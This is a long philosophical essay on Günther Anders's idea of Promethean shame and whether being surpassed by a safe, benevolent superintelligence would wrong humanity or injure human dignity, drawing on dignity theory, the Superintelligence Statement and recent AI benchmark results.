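# Promethean Shame and the Dignity of a Surpassed Humanity

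## The question and the words it needs

Promethean shame, named by the philosopher Günther Anders in 1942, is the shame people feel at the humiliatingly high quality of things they have made. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. According to a later claim, permanently losing humanity's place as the most capable mind to such a system would injure human dignity, even if the system were safe and kind. Critics answer that the loss would hurt human vanity but wrong nobody.

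A benevolent superintelligence is a superintelligent system that, by stipulation, is safe and serves human interests well, so any remaining objection to it is not about danger. Suppose such a system finds cures for most cancers and for Alzheimer's disease, and the cures reach everyone who needs them. It gives farmers, judges and mathematicians better advice than any human expert could. It tells the truth and shares the wealth it creates. Humans will never catch up with it, however much they study and however many generations pass. The dispute is over whether the system or its builders have wronged anyone.

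Someone who answers yes may mean any of three things. The feeling claim is that people will feel ashamed or humiliated beside such a system. The welfare claim adds that this feeling will make their lives worse. The dignity claim is that people suffer an injury to their dignity, whatever they feel.

In ordinary life, these can occur separately. An amateur violinist can wince at how well a soloist plays and be no worse off, going home to practise more happily than before. A candidate who loses a job to a better-qualified rival may be miserable for a year although the employer did her no wrong. A landlord who films his tenant through a hidden camera wrongs him even if the tenant never finds out. Evidence about whether people would hate to fall behind a machine or soon get used to it therefore does not settle the dignity claim, which needs moral argument. Experiments and surveys can test the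 feeling claim fairly directly. Testing the welfare claim requires following people for longer and weighing the effects on them against the good the system does, since a person may feel smaller and still be glad of the cure.

Feelings can still count as evidence about wrongs, within limits. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear on thin ice is fitting because the ice is dangerous, while fear of a harmless spider may be just as strong but is not fitting. If humiliation before a superior machine were fitting, it would be evidence of a real injury. A debunking argument is meant to block that inference by showing that a belief or feeling is poor evidence because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was correct. For example, parents' belief that their baby is unusually beautiful is poor evidence, since affection would have persuaded them in any case.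 A critic who suspects that people mind losing first place only because they are creatures who compete for rank is making the same kind of argument about shame.

Writers on the subject do not always separate the loss of human dignity from the threat to human survival. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan warns that humanity may engineer "the end of its own primacy" and that human dignity will erode. He worries that moral reasoning will lose its place once people treat human judgement as inferior to machine optimisation, then turns immediately to misaligned systems and human survival. In the benevolent case survival is not threatened, but the worry about dignity is harder to assess than his essay suggests, because human judgement really would be inferior on most questions and people would be accurate in treating it so. The dispute is about whether treating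 it that way can injure anyone even when it is accurate.

### Shame, humiliation and a person's sense of worth

Shame is the painful sense of being seen, by others or oneself, as defective. A man who never learned to read feels it when a receptionist hands him a form and he says he left his glasses at home. Nobody has mistreated him, and the receptionist may not have noticed anything.

Humiliation goes further, lowering a person in a way that gives them reason to think their self-respect has been injured. A clerk at a benefits office humiliates a claimant when he makes her describe a medical problem loudly enough for the whole queue to hear. The idea comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, whose book *The Decent Society* (1996) describes a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people. Margalit holds that only people can humiliate, though they need not intend to, and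 that old age or disability humiliates only in a metaphorical sense.

"Humiliation" also names the feeling. In *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, Statman (2000) argues that philosophers lose touch with psychological reality by explaining humiliation as violated dignity. His own account doesn't rely on a theory of the special dignity that all humans share. On a psychological account like his, a person can be thoroughly humiliated while the dignity claim remains unsettled, so a survey in which respondents report humiliation is primarily evidence for the feeling claim.

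Self-respect is a person's sense of having equal moral worth, and it does not depend on achievement. A cleaner who tells the chief executive not to shout at her shows self-respect, even if she does not think she is good at anything. Self-esteem is a person's opinion of their own abilities and achievements, usually formed by comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect gives the example of someone who thinks well of himself for being a good joke-teller, without thinking that this makes him a good person. Meeting a funnier colleague could lower his self-esteem without affecting his self-respect.

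The line between the two is less clear than these examples make it look. The encyclopedia entry also describes evaluative self-respect, which depends on whether a person's character and conduct meet standards they have good reason to accept. A surgeon may have built her life around giving patients the best care anyone can give, and a machine could put that standard out of her reach through no fault of hers. The political philosopher John Rawls used "self-respect" more broadly still, to include a person's conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out and their confidence that they can do so. He argued that justice requires institutions to support self-respect. By Rawls's definition, a mathematician who no longer sees the point of proving theorems has lost some self-respect. By the narrower definition used here, she has lost self-esteem and perhaps a purpose, but her sense of equal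 worth may be intact.

Status is a place in a ranking that others recognise, and here the ranking is mainly one of mental ability. The strongest player in a village chess club loses status when a stronger player moves to the village, although she plays as well as before. Status differs from worth, and people can usually tell the difference. *Vocab. for Dignitarian Society* (2012), an essay on rank and equality, allows that rank can coexist with equal dignity for all where it only marks levels of authority in an organisation. Rank becomes a problem when people use it to demean those below them. A junior doctor can take a consultant's instructions all day without insult, but the consultant can insult them with a single sneer in front of a patient.

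### Two senses of dignity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry lists four broad meanings of the word: a composed bearing, integrity, high social position, and the unearned worth that all humans share equally. The last two matter most here.

Dignity as rank is the honour that comes with a high position in a hierarchy. Everyone in a courtroom stands when the judge comes in, but she loses that honour when she retires. Dignity as standing is the moral worth each person has equally, regardless of ability. A nurse respects it when she draws the curtain before washing a patient with advanced dementia, even though the patient would not notice if she left it open.

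The older sense of "dignity" is rank. According to the encyclopedia, the word had no settled use in English for universal, unearned worth until about 1830–1850, and Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as a "rank of elevation". Some philosophers think the modern sense grew out of the old one. Jeremy Waldron argues that people of low rank gradually claimed for everyone the rights that had belonged to nobles, so that human dignity is a high rank that all humans now hold. Margalit (2007), in *Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification*, likewise compares respect for humans to the respect once owed to aristocrats. Both honour people for who they are and not for what they do, he writes, and the family whose name all humans carry is humanity.

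A high rank is usually a rank above something else, and philosophers disagree about whether human dignity requires humans to rank above other beings. George Kateb holds that the human species has dignity as well as each individual, and he calls the dignity of the species "stature". He describes humanity as "the highest species on earth—so far". If dignity includes such a claim to supremacy, the mere existence of a superintelligence would put it at risk. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, calls the supremacist view self-flattery and finds nothing in the concept of dignity that commits anyone to it, since other species could have a dignity of their own. Remy Debes similarly argued in 2009 that an account of human dignity must identify a distinctive value that humans have, but not necessarily one that only humans have. If rationality turned out to be the basis of dignity,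 he argued, nobody would want to reject that basis on discovering that whales or Martians were rational too.

The dignity claim faces a different difficulty in each sense of the word. If dignity means rank, a superintelligence clearly takes some of it away by displacing humanity from first place, but it is much less clear that anyone has a right to first place. If dignity means standing, an injury would be serious, but it is hard to see how a cleverer being could diminish a worth that never depended on cleverness. Defenders of the claim have to show either that the species' rank matters morally or that living beneath a superior mind violates people's equal standing for some reason beyond the difference in ability.

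They also have to show the right type of injury. In Etinson's example, a thief steals the bicycle that a woman named Sheila locked outside work. The thief has wronged her, but few people would say he has violated her human dignity. Etinson then supposes that Sheila is disabled, that the bicycle is a costly model built for her, and that the thief planned the theft to take away her only means of getting around alone. Now the theft does look like an assault on dignity. Etinson concludes that dignity protects people from humiliation and degradation in particular, and that many wrongs do not violate it. On some other theories, any violation of a person's rights violates their dignity. But if Etinson is right, a complaint that developers built a superintelligence without asking the public could be sound and still fail to support the dignity claim.

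### An objection that safety research cannot remove

The dignity claim matters most to people who think nobody should ever build superintelligence, because danger is an awkward basis for saying "never". Someone who objects because the system might kill or enslave people has to allow that the objection weakens as safety research improves, and that it would disappear if researchers solved the problem. The dignity claim does not weaken in this way, because it is supposed to hold even if superintelligence is benevolent. But anyone who relies on it alone must be ready to say, even to people who will die without the cures superintelligence could bring, that the injury to dignity outweighs those cures.

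The best-known public appeal on the subject, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, calls instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. A forum user, plex (2025), had posted the text by 22 October in *Statement on Superintelligence*, and a count from July 2026 lists 71,390 signatories. The blogger thezvi presents the prohibition as temporary in the title of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety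 measures.

The word "dignity" appears once in the note of context above the demand, but not in the demand itself. The note lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence through "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" to extinction. The press release also mentions an "erosion of dignity and human control". Neither text explains what the loss of dignity would consist of, or whether people would still lose it if the problem of control were solved.

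The condition about public support leaves some room for the dignity claim. Voters who believed that a kindly superior would degrade them could withhold their support indefinitely, however good the safety research became. But the Statement still leaves the decision to the public, and a strict believer in the dignity claim would say that a majority vote cannot make the injury acceptable, at least to the people who voted against.

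### Where AI stands against human experts

No existing system matches the one in the example, though AI has already passed most human experts in some kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 claims that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of an advanced mathematics test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the test, reports that a June revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable. Very few people could ever have attempted such problems. If humanity lost a place here, most people had held it only through a small number of specialists, and it is not obvious that everyone else lost any status of their own.

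The same model did far worse on problems that mathematicians had not solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem, and required a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. This result shows a limit of the model, but it hardly puts humans ahead, since no person had settled the other conjectures either.

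AI systems show clearer weaknesses on long professional tasks. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), a Polish news report from November, describes a Google DeepMind test of 200 tasks that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. One task is to check whether the doors and windows in a building's floor plans agree with the sections and elevations. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements on a weighted average, which does not mean it finished 56.6% of the jobs without error. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's estimate that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research assignments without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March. OpenAI says the agents still struggle with research judgement and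 with planning experiments, and that people often have to correct work that looked finished.

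## Günther Anders's account of Promethean shame

In 1942, Günther Anders believed he saw a man feel ashamed in front of several machines, although no machine at the time could prove a theorem or check a floor plan. Anders (1902–1992) grew up in Breslau as Günther Stern, the son of two psychologists, and took his doctorate under the philosopher Edmund Husserl. He fled Germany in 1933 and reached the United States in 1936, where his jobs included factory worker and Hollywood props boy. He returned to Europe in 1950, settled in Vienna, and became a leading figure in the movement against nuclear weapons.

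Anders's essay on Promethean shame is the first in his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). The essay appeared in English in 2016, in Anders and Müller's *Prometheanism*. In December 2025, the University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation of the whole book, which Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced as the first in English. A reviewer in Against the Current (2026) writes that the time has largely passed when people knew Anders mainly as Martin Heidegger's student or Hannah Arendt's husband.

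Anders's essay on shame is about people who would like to be things. He dedicated the book to the memory of his father, William Stern, who he says permanently instilled in him the idea of human dignity. Stern had defended the idea of the person against psychologists who left it out. Anders thought his father was slow to see that people are turned into things by how others actually treat them, not by how scientists describe them. Stern learned this when the Nazis disgraced him and drove him out overnight.

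### The man who hid his hands

In March 1942 Anders toured a technical exhibition in California with an acquaintance he calls T., and he wrote about it in his diary on four days that month. He soon stopped looking at the exhibits and watched T. instead. Each time one of the more complicated machines began to run, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He held his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such heavy, clumsy old tools among machines that worked so precisely. T. said nothing more until long after they had left.

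T. never said that he was ashamed. Anders infers it from his behaviour and treats the silence as further support, since a person who feels shame tries to hide it. He compares T. with his forebears, who would have behaved this way in front of people in authority or their social superiors. In Anders's view, T. regards the lathe as a higher class of being, which goes further than having a low opinion of one of his abilities, such as thinking his hands clumsier than a lathe.

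Anders thinks T. is ashamed of his birth, as people could be in the old social order, but in the more literal sense of having been born. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, while T. came from the blind, ancient and uncalculated process of procreation and birth. Anders calls this basic flaw *natum esse*, Latin for "having been born". T.'s clumsy hands embarrass him too, but they are only what one would expect from such an origin. In the poem that precedes the essay, the speaker longs to be one of the machines, so that nobody would ever learn that he once swam in a womb like a fish.

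This kind of shame has no practical remedy, because T. cannot change his origin. If he were ashamed only of being slow, he could practise or buy a better tool.

### From pride to shame

In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, and modern writers made him a hero of human independence. Anders describes Promethean pride as pride in owing everything, including oneself, to oneself alone. He thinks it was typical of the nineteenth-century self-made man and that traces of it survive.

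Anders writes that Prometheus won too completely, and this pride gave way to feeling inferior and wretched in front of his own work. He asks, "Who am I anyway?", like a court dwarf among his own machines. He may still wish that he had made himself, but for a different reason. The self-made man resented the thought that God or nature had made him, whereas T. is troubled that nobody made him at all, which he thinks puts him below every manufactured object in the room.

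Anders rejects T.'s opinion of the machines. He calls the shame a variant of a classic error, the "exchange of maker and made". The phrase comes from the *Confessions*, which the Christian bishop Augustine wrote around the year 400. Augustine thought the worst religious mistake was to worship a created thing and so give it the honour due to its creator. T. makes a similar exchange when he ranks the machines above the people who built them.

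Anders identifies one point where the comparison fails. For Augustine, humans are themselves creatures, so the honour that an idolater misdirects belongs to God. In Promethean shame, humans figure only as makers, and the honour they give their products is honour they owe to themselves. Anders therefore calls what T. does *Selbstentwürdigung*, stripping oneself of dignity, rather than arrogance. He adds a legend from Molussia, the imaginary country of one of his novels. The god Bamba creates the mountains and then makes himself invisible for ever because he is ashamed of not being a mountain.

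### Ashamed of not being a thing

When Anders read the diary entries to other people, some called the idea absurd, some said they had never seen such shame, and others thought it was only a new name for reification, or turning people into things. Critics of industry had been complaining about reification for a century, and they assumed that people mind being treated as things. A packer, for example, has good reason to be offended when her supervisor calls her a "unit".

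T. would not have been offended. Anders argues that reification has reached a stage where people accept that things are superior, judge themselves by the standards that apply to things, and see not yet being things as a defect in themselves. Over time this judgement becomes second nature, and they feel it directly as shame. Anders considered calling the emotion *Dingscham*, "thing-shame", but dropped the name because it suggests that T. was ashamed of having become a thing, when he was ashamed of not having become one.

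Anders uses make-up as an example of people welcoming their own reification. He writes that young women would not think of appearing in company with bare fingernails, and that their nails became presentable only when they had the same dead polish as the equipment their fingers had to handle. In his account, "naked" had come to mean a body that nobody had worked on, whether or not it was clothed. This is one of his weaker examples, because people painted themselves for thousands of years before there was machinery to imitate, and a woman who varnishes her nails may simply like the colour.

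### A faulty construction

Anders says that T. has "deserted" to the camp of the devices. T. looks at himself from their side and despises himself as they would if they could. The clearest deserter in the essay is an American air force instructor, who told his cadets that a human being, as nature had produced him, was a "faulty construction" for the work he had to do. The instructor may have been joking, but he had to think of the body as a machine to find this fault in it, because only something that was constructed can be badly constructed.

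In the essay, Anders calls it undeniable that machines surpass humans in strength, speed and precision, and that computing machines surpass human thinking. The instructor has a different failing in mind. He needs the cadet as a component of an aircraft, and the cadet does not fit. The cadet cannot even serve as raw material, because he already has a shape, and it is the wrong one.

Anders has the instructor reject one possible consolation for the cadets, that machines are rigid while human dignity consists in being alive, adaptable and free. The instructor replies that engineers rebuild the world of products, taken as a whole, every day for new tasks, while a rocket builder's body hardly differs from a cave dweller's. By his standard, the products are free and the people are stuck. In his version of the Icarus story, the wax on the wings holds but Icarus himself gives out, and the wings could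 conquer the sky if he could throw himself off as ballast.

The exchange shows the risk of basing human dignity on something humans do better than machines, because that dignity lasts only as long as the advantage does. Adaptability looked like a safe choice, but the instructor could claim it for machines by describing them as a developing system instead of as single objects.

The instructor's difficulty is one case of what Anders calls the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*), the daily growing distance between people and the world of their products. Human capacities develop at different speeds, so people can build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture what it would do. They can kill hundreds of thousands with bombs without being able to mourn them or repent. Conscience likewise lags behind knowledge. The body lags furthest behind, and this is where Promethean shame mainly arises.

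Anders gives one example of someone who tried to close the gap, a bomber pilot whose story had appeared in American newspapers. The pilot had helped destroy cities during the war without giving it much thought. Afterwards he tried to grasp what he had done, failed, and fled to a monastery. After a year there he told the press, "I still don't get it."

Anders thinks products may be changing so fast that the people who live among them cannot possibly keep up, so it does not follow that people ought to. He wants philosophers to determine the limits of imagination, feeling and responsibility as well as reason, whereas the instructor would rather move them.

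### Human engineering

The attempt to move the body's limits went by the English name "human engineering". Anders, who says he exaggerates to make a tendency visible, describes how trainers put volunteers into freezing chambers, low-pressure chambers and centrifuges. The trainers were looking for limits that could still be moved, rather than trying to learn what the body is like. They found the most a volunteer could bear, drilled him until he was used to it, then pushed the limit a little further and began again. The target depended on the device. An aircraft that had to fly through icing conditions, for example, needed a crew that could work in them.

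Anders thinks human engineering reverses the usual relation of supply and demand. Advertisers may create a desire for a product, but a human still feels that desire. Here the demand comes from the device, and people try to supply bodies that satisfy it. Engineers see what a device could do with a better operator, and they begin to think it should do it. Teachers used to say that it was wrong to stunt a gifted child, and Anders believes that people had come to feel the same way about machines, even the hydrogen bomb. He suspects that much of the anger at the bomb's critics was indignation that anyone would want to stop a talented device from developing.

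Anders compares the volunteers to young people in initiation rites, who suffer an ordeal so that the adults of the tribe will accept them. Here the machines are the adults, and growing up means giving up one's humanity. A volunteer may become able to perform one movement at a height and speed that no untrained person could survive, but the rest of him is then an unwanted by-product, like the heat from a light bulb.

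The volunteer doesn't find any of this dehumanising. Anders writes that, if asked what would become of him as a human being, he would say this was a matter for another department. Unlike the generations of workers who had protested that their employers used them, he worries that there may be a limit to how far anyone can use him.

### Why the natural body is not sacred

Anders explicitly denies that he is defending the human body against tampering. He has no sympathy with the "metaphysical conservative", who holds that human nature is good because it is as it is. He argues that what exists is not obligatory merely because it exists. Nature does not seem to require species to stay fixed, since they mutate freely. Even if every species had stayed the same since the beginning, this would prove nothing about right and wrong. Anders goes further and says that science has left people in a morally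 indifferent world, where their moral problems drift without roots, like cut flowers.

Anders objects to people changing themselves for the sake of their devices and taking the devices as their measure. They stop being their own measure and so lose some or all of their freedom. Someone who has an operation so that she can walk without pain alters her body for a purpose of her own, whereas a warehouse worker who takes stimulants to keep up with a conveyor belt alters his to suit the belt. Anders's objection applies to the worker, and would still apply if he had volunteered and enjoyed the work. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) is right that Anders, unlike many critics of technology, is not nostalgic.

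Anders finds it hard to say whether the human engineer is arrogant or modest. Rebuilding the human being is far bolder than building the tower of Babel, whose builders only exceeded the permitted size for a building. Yet the engineer's aim is to make people submit. Anders thinks the engineer is guilty of both *Anmaßung* (presumption) and *Anmessung* (fitting something to a measure), two German words that nearly coincide. He calls this attitude "hybrid humility", where "hybrid" suggests hubris as well as crossbreeding.

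Anders explains the paradox through the religious ban on suicide. As he reads it, the suicide's offense is to destroy himself in a way that only the highest power has a right to, not to want to be a god. Anders finds human engineering even more presumptuous, because a suicide brings forward a death that would have come anyway, whereas the engineer invents an injury that neither God nor nature would ever have inflicted. In a theological report that Anders imagines for the year 2000, man makes himself the master only so that he can make himself a servant in a new way.

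### The malaise of uniqueness

People also fall short of their products because they die and cannot be replaced. When a light bulb burns out, its owner can screw in another of the same make. Anders calls this "industrial reincarnation" and compares it to Plato's philosophy, in which individual things are copies of eternal ideas. A mass-produced article is a copy of a model and can return for as long as someone keeps the model in production, but no such model exists for a person. When the Nazis burned books in 1933, they destroyed copies, and by the 1950s the same works were on sale again in their thousands.

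In the mid-1940s Anders visited a dying man in a California hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could preserve him like fruit. He complained that they had no "spare men" in stock either, though there were spare parts for everything else. His last words to Anders were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders tells the story to prove that Promethean shame is real shame. But in everyday English the man's question means only "Isn't it a pity?", and Anders may have heard more in it because he had a theory of shame.

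Anders agrees that an employer can fill a dead man's post, but he holds that the dead man's self is not replaced, because the replacement means himself when he says "I". This answers the objection that modern life has already made people interchangeable. Humanists used to say that being irreplaceable in this way made every person precious. Someone who suffers from the "malaise of uniqueness" sees it as an unfair disadvantage and is ashamed of it.

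Anders thinks people can feel malaise at existing in only one copy without positively wanting to exist in many, just as they do not want to die but few want to live for millions of years, which nobody can even imagine. He thinks this malaise explains why people take and keep so many photographs, a craze he names "iconomania", because a photograph gives its subject something like a spare copy. Film stars exist in thousands of copies and never age on the screen, and he thinks the public adores them because they have come closest to being branded products. Photographs are a compromise, since they multiply a person only in appearance, but Anders allows that they may still be the best solution because they let people share a little in the life of products and remain themselves.

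### What shame is

The strongest objection Anders faces is that "shame" is only a metaphor here, because a person feels real shame before somebody who might see the flaw, and machines have no eyes. Before replying, he works out what shame is.

Anders analyzes shame as having two objects, the flaw and an authority before whom the person is ashamed. He uses the Latin word *coram*, "in the presence of", for this authority. The ashamed person wants the authority not to see him and cares little whether he sees it. So far this agrees with the ordinary idea of shame.

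Anders adds that shame is a failure to identify with oneself. His example is a man with a hunched back who shares everybody else's idea of how a human body should look. The man can neither accept nor deny that he is "the one with the hump". He goes back and forth between the two without settling on either, so his shame does not end.

Anders thinks the man with the hump is ashamed precisely because he cannot help having it, though a well-meaning moralist tells him that this is why he need not be ashamed. People claim to be free and wholly themselves, but then come up against something they are and never chose, such as a body, a sex or a birth. Anders calls this a person's "ontic dowry" (*ontische Mitgift*), meaning what comes along with existing at all. He first set out the theory in a French work, *Pathologie de la liberté*, and it fits his early picture of human beings as outsiders in the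 world. Heidegger described people as already at home in a world, whereas Anders, according to e-flux's *Unworldliness*, began from their being "un-worlded".

Guilt therefore plays a smaller part in shame than moralists suppose. Anders remarks in a note that people feel ashamed when they are falsely accused, and perhaps then most of all. Under dictatorships, an innocent defendant's blush sometimes convinced both the court and the defendant of his guilt. If Anders is right, how ashamed a person feels is weak evidence of whether he has anything to be ashamed of.

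Shame can also run in the opposite direction, when a person is ashamed of being an "I". A stranger asks a small child her name, and she hides in her mother's skirt. Until then she was simply part of her family, and the question forces her to stand out as one particular person. She has no flaw to conceal and has never claimed to be a free individual. A speaker in front of a crowd and a foreigner in a strange town feel something similar. Anders thinks this shame is probably older and more widespread than the hunchbacked man's shame at his body.

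Anders then answers the objection that people cannot feel ashamed before machines because machines have no eyes. When a patient describes a pain as "dull", no sensible doctor objects that only knives can be dull, and Anders thinks words for states of mind deserve the same trust. He also denies that people ordinarily experience things as blind. Although he does not believe that chairs can see, he says that anyone who tries to hold on to the thought that his own chair has never seen him will find it surprisingly eerie. If people reason about their shame at all, he suggests, they infer from it that the machine sees them ("I am ashamed before what is superior to me, so it sees me"), rather than inferring from the machine's blindness that they need not be ashamed.

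The remaining question is whether Promethean shame also involves a failure to identify with oneself. Anders admits that T.'s visit to the exhibition could be taken for a metaphor, because the shame does not really break out when someone merely looks at machines. He therefore turns to people who have to operate them.

A new worker on an assembly line has a paradoxical task, since he must concentrate as hard as he can on working automatically. A violinist also has to practise until her movements come naturally, but she makes the violin an extension of her body, while the worker has to make himself an extension of the machine. As long as he succeeds, he does not notice himself. When an itch, a wandering mind or a slow hand makes him fall behind the belt, he becomes aware of himself as the thing that went wrong.

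Anders describes the meeting as one between two versions of the same man. The one who looks is still the obedient machine part he was a second ago, and he judges by the machine's standard. He sees his old self, including his body, left over from before there were machines. He can neither identify with it nor disown it. The hunchbacked man had the same predicament, but here the flaw is the whole human being. In *Modern Times* (1936), Charlie Chaplin plays a factory worker who keeps making machine-like movements after he has left the machine. Anders thinks the film had gone out of date, because a worker of the 1950s was dismayed to find that there was still a person left in him.

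Anders also looks for support in jazz, in a passage that has aged badly. He takes jazz dancing to be a ritual in which people become machines for an evening, and argues that they would not need it if they managed to become machines at work.

### An error about honour

By the end of the essay Anders has argued that Promethean shame is a real emotion, but he never withdraws the verdict in his diary that it rests on an error. He accepts that the machines are superior, yet he thinks T.'s shame is not fitting, because T. himself is owed the honour he gives to them. Anyone who takes such shame as evidence of an injury to dignity therefore cannot cite Anders in support.

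Anders's account also differs from the later dignity claim on who does the harm. T. lowered himself, and nobody at the exhibition did anything to him. The engineers had not built the machines to belittle visitors. Anders plainly thinks that instructors and employers encourage people to lower themselves, but the degradation he describes happens when people adopt the machine's standard, which they can refuse to do.

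Anders is less clear about why people are owed this honour. In the diary, the reason is that they are the makers. Yet when he explains why hardly anyone feels proud of modern machines, he says that 99 per cent of his contemporaries had no part in making them. If making earns the honour, only a small number of inventors and engineers deserve it, and T. may have been right to claim none of it. Nor can Anders appeal to the goodness of human nature, since he rejects that argument. The most consistent reading is that people owe it to themselves to remain their own measure, because that is part of being free. He never argues for this separately, so the essay is unlikely to persuade a reader who values freedom less than he does.

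On this reading, living beside a benevolent superintelligence would not in itself degrade anyone. People could know it was better than them at everything and still decide for themselves what their lives were for. They would degrade themselves by letting the system make that decision, however kindly. Anders makes the same point in his story about General MacArthur and a computer, where he calls letting a machine decide about a war a historic defeat, even though its answer was the merciful one.

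In a note, Anders describes people who find it disgraceful for anyone to feel ashamed in front of a machine. He calls their reaction "shame over shame" and says that it may be the first corrective to the error. Unlike T.'s shame, it would be fitting, because Anders thinks there is something to be ashamed of. In the last sentence of the essay, he uses the idea against his critics, writing that anyone who denies that Promethean shame exists does so because admitting it would make him blush.

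## How far Anders's observations support his account

The last sentence of the essay implies that denying Promethean shame is a sign of feeling it. If so, anyone who disagrees with Anders will seem to prove him right, and readers can judge whether the shame is real only from what he saw and heard, which was not much. He watched T. at one exhibition and sat with one dying patient. He had also worked in a Californian factory, where the phrase he heard most often was "Forget about it", which he took as a warning to know no more than the job required. He learned of other cases, like the bomber pilot's, second-hand. For the instructor's "faulty construction", he cites a book by the journalist Robert Jungk.

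Anders found another case in a Reuters report. In May 1956 an American crew dropped a hydrogen bomb six kilometres from its target because the pilot had failed to operate a lever. Thomas Power, who ran the air force's research command, explained that such things can happen when one is dealing with human beings. Anders takes this to mean more than "to err is human". He thinks Power regarded a person as an unsuitable component for so perfect a device. Perhaps he did, but a commander excusing a pilot could have used the same words without comparing people with machines.

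Anders chose cases like these as illustrations, so they clarify what he means by the shame but cannot show how many people felt it.

### Exaggeration as a method

Anders admits in his introduction that the essays exaggerate. He calls them "occasional philosophy", a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from a particular part of present-day life, such as television. He argues that some phenomena are invisible to the naked eye, and that anyone studying them must either exaggerate or give up on knowing them. He compares his method to the microscope and the telescope, which also enlarge things to get at the truth.

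Anders thinks feelings need to be exaggerated because the Promethean gap leaves many new ones half-formed. Some people try and fail to catch up with their products, and the attempt shows only in panic or other disturbed behaviour. A writer who portrays such half-formed feelings will make them sharper than they are, and Anders does so deliberately. He works out where a change in people is heading and describes them as if they were already there, even when they have got only halfway. He considers this fair because he saw exaggeration in the age itself, for instance in human engineering.

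The comparison with the microscope covers only part of this procedure. A biologist who enlarges a cell four hundred times knows the magnification, and a colleague can look at the same slide. Extending a trend is a forecast, which needs observations from at least two different times. Anders observed T. in 1942, but for the earlier period he has the proud self-made man of the nineteenth century, a type rather than a person he observed.

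The method also makes his observations hard to use as evidence. When Anders writes that people are ashamed, he may mean that many already are, that a few are beginning to be, or that they will be if things go on as they are. He occasionally states the limits of a claim, as when he says it would be a "philosophical exaggeration" to claim that everybody shares the dying patient's wish for spare copies of himself. Mostly he leaves readers to judge how much he is exaggerating.

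### Pride, shame and reification

Some who heard Anders read from his diary objected that humans had made the machines, so their natural and rightful attitude was pride, and that it was absurd to suppose a producer would blush before his own products. Anders replies that the "we" in "we made them" is empty. At most a few researchers, inventors and experts could say it, and the other 99 per cent encounter the machines as something foreign. Even factory workers feel no pride, because each performs one small step and the finished article shows no trace of it. Most people encounter products as goods for sale, and he calls the shopping street a permanent exhibition of what one does not have. He says that a real visitor seeing a computer at work for the first time shakes his head and whispers, "My God, what it can do!", and that one who shouted "What fellows we are, to have made that!" would be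 an invented clown.

Anders argues persuasively that people are not proud of machines, but they need not be ashamed in front of them either. The man who whispers is invented, like the clown, and he could be whispering because he is impressed or wondering about his job.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Anders's definition, by which the shame concerns things that people have made themselves. If 99 per cent of people experience the machines as foreign, a computer is to them much like a mountain, and they don't feel the particular shame of being outdone by their own work. Later, when he discusses mass-produced goods, Anders says his subject is that we feel inferior to our products although we produce them, which relies on the same "we" that he refused to allow his critics. He could answer that only the philosopher needs to notice who made the machines, and that T. could feel the shame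 without thinking about it. In that case, T. may have felt ordinary inferiority, which Anders merely described in a new way.

Other listeners thought T. showed only reification. Anders's distinction between objecting to being treated as a thing and being ashamed of not being one is real, and it should show in what people complain about. A clerk who resents reification objects when her employer uses a staff number instead of her name, while a clerk with Promethean shame would envy the calculating machine on the next desk because it never gets tired or needs to eat. T. made neither complaint, so it is impossible to tell from his behaviour which he felt. The dying patient is better evidence because he did speak, and he regretted that nobody could replace him.

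In a note, Anders supports the idea of desertion with a comparison from politics. Over the previous twenty-five years, he writes, threatened people had often adopted the standards and even the feelings of those who threatened them, believing they were acting freely. The comparison makes it easier to believe that someone could take a hostile view of himself. It does not explain why T. would, because the machines in the exhibition could not punish him for refusing to change sides, as a dictator can.

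### What could count against the theory

Someone else told Anders that he had never been able to observe such a shame. Anders replied that this was quite possible, because one can seldom observe it directly. Familiar kinds of shame, he says, arise between people and disturb their dealings with each other, but when someone is ashamed before a machine, usually nobody else is there to notice. He adds that shame makes people hide. An ashamed person wants to vanish but cannot, so he becomes ashamed of his shame too. To end this, he hides the shame behind the opposite attitude and acts indifferent or brazen. Anders explains the bikini in this way, as the work of Americans who were ashamed of seeming prudish. He also compares the ashamed person to someone in a torn dress who acts as if it were not torn.

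People do hide shame behind indifference or boasting. But if these count as signs of shame, along with silence and lowered eyes, it is hard to think of anything T. could have done at the exhibition to show that he was not ashamed. If nothing could have shown this, the way he did behave is poor evidence of shame.

In his diary Anders calls his idea a "hypothesis", yet in the same entry he describes T.'s behaviour as unambiguous. The behaviour could have several more mundane explanations. T. may have clasped his hands behind his back to avoid touching anything, as visitors to exhibitions often do, and he may have gone quiet because he could not follow the guide. He may even have been ashamed, but of looking ignorant in front of the guide or Anders, which would be the ordinary shame of one person before another. Anders does not record asking him about it.

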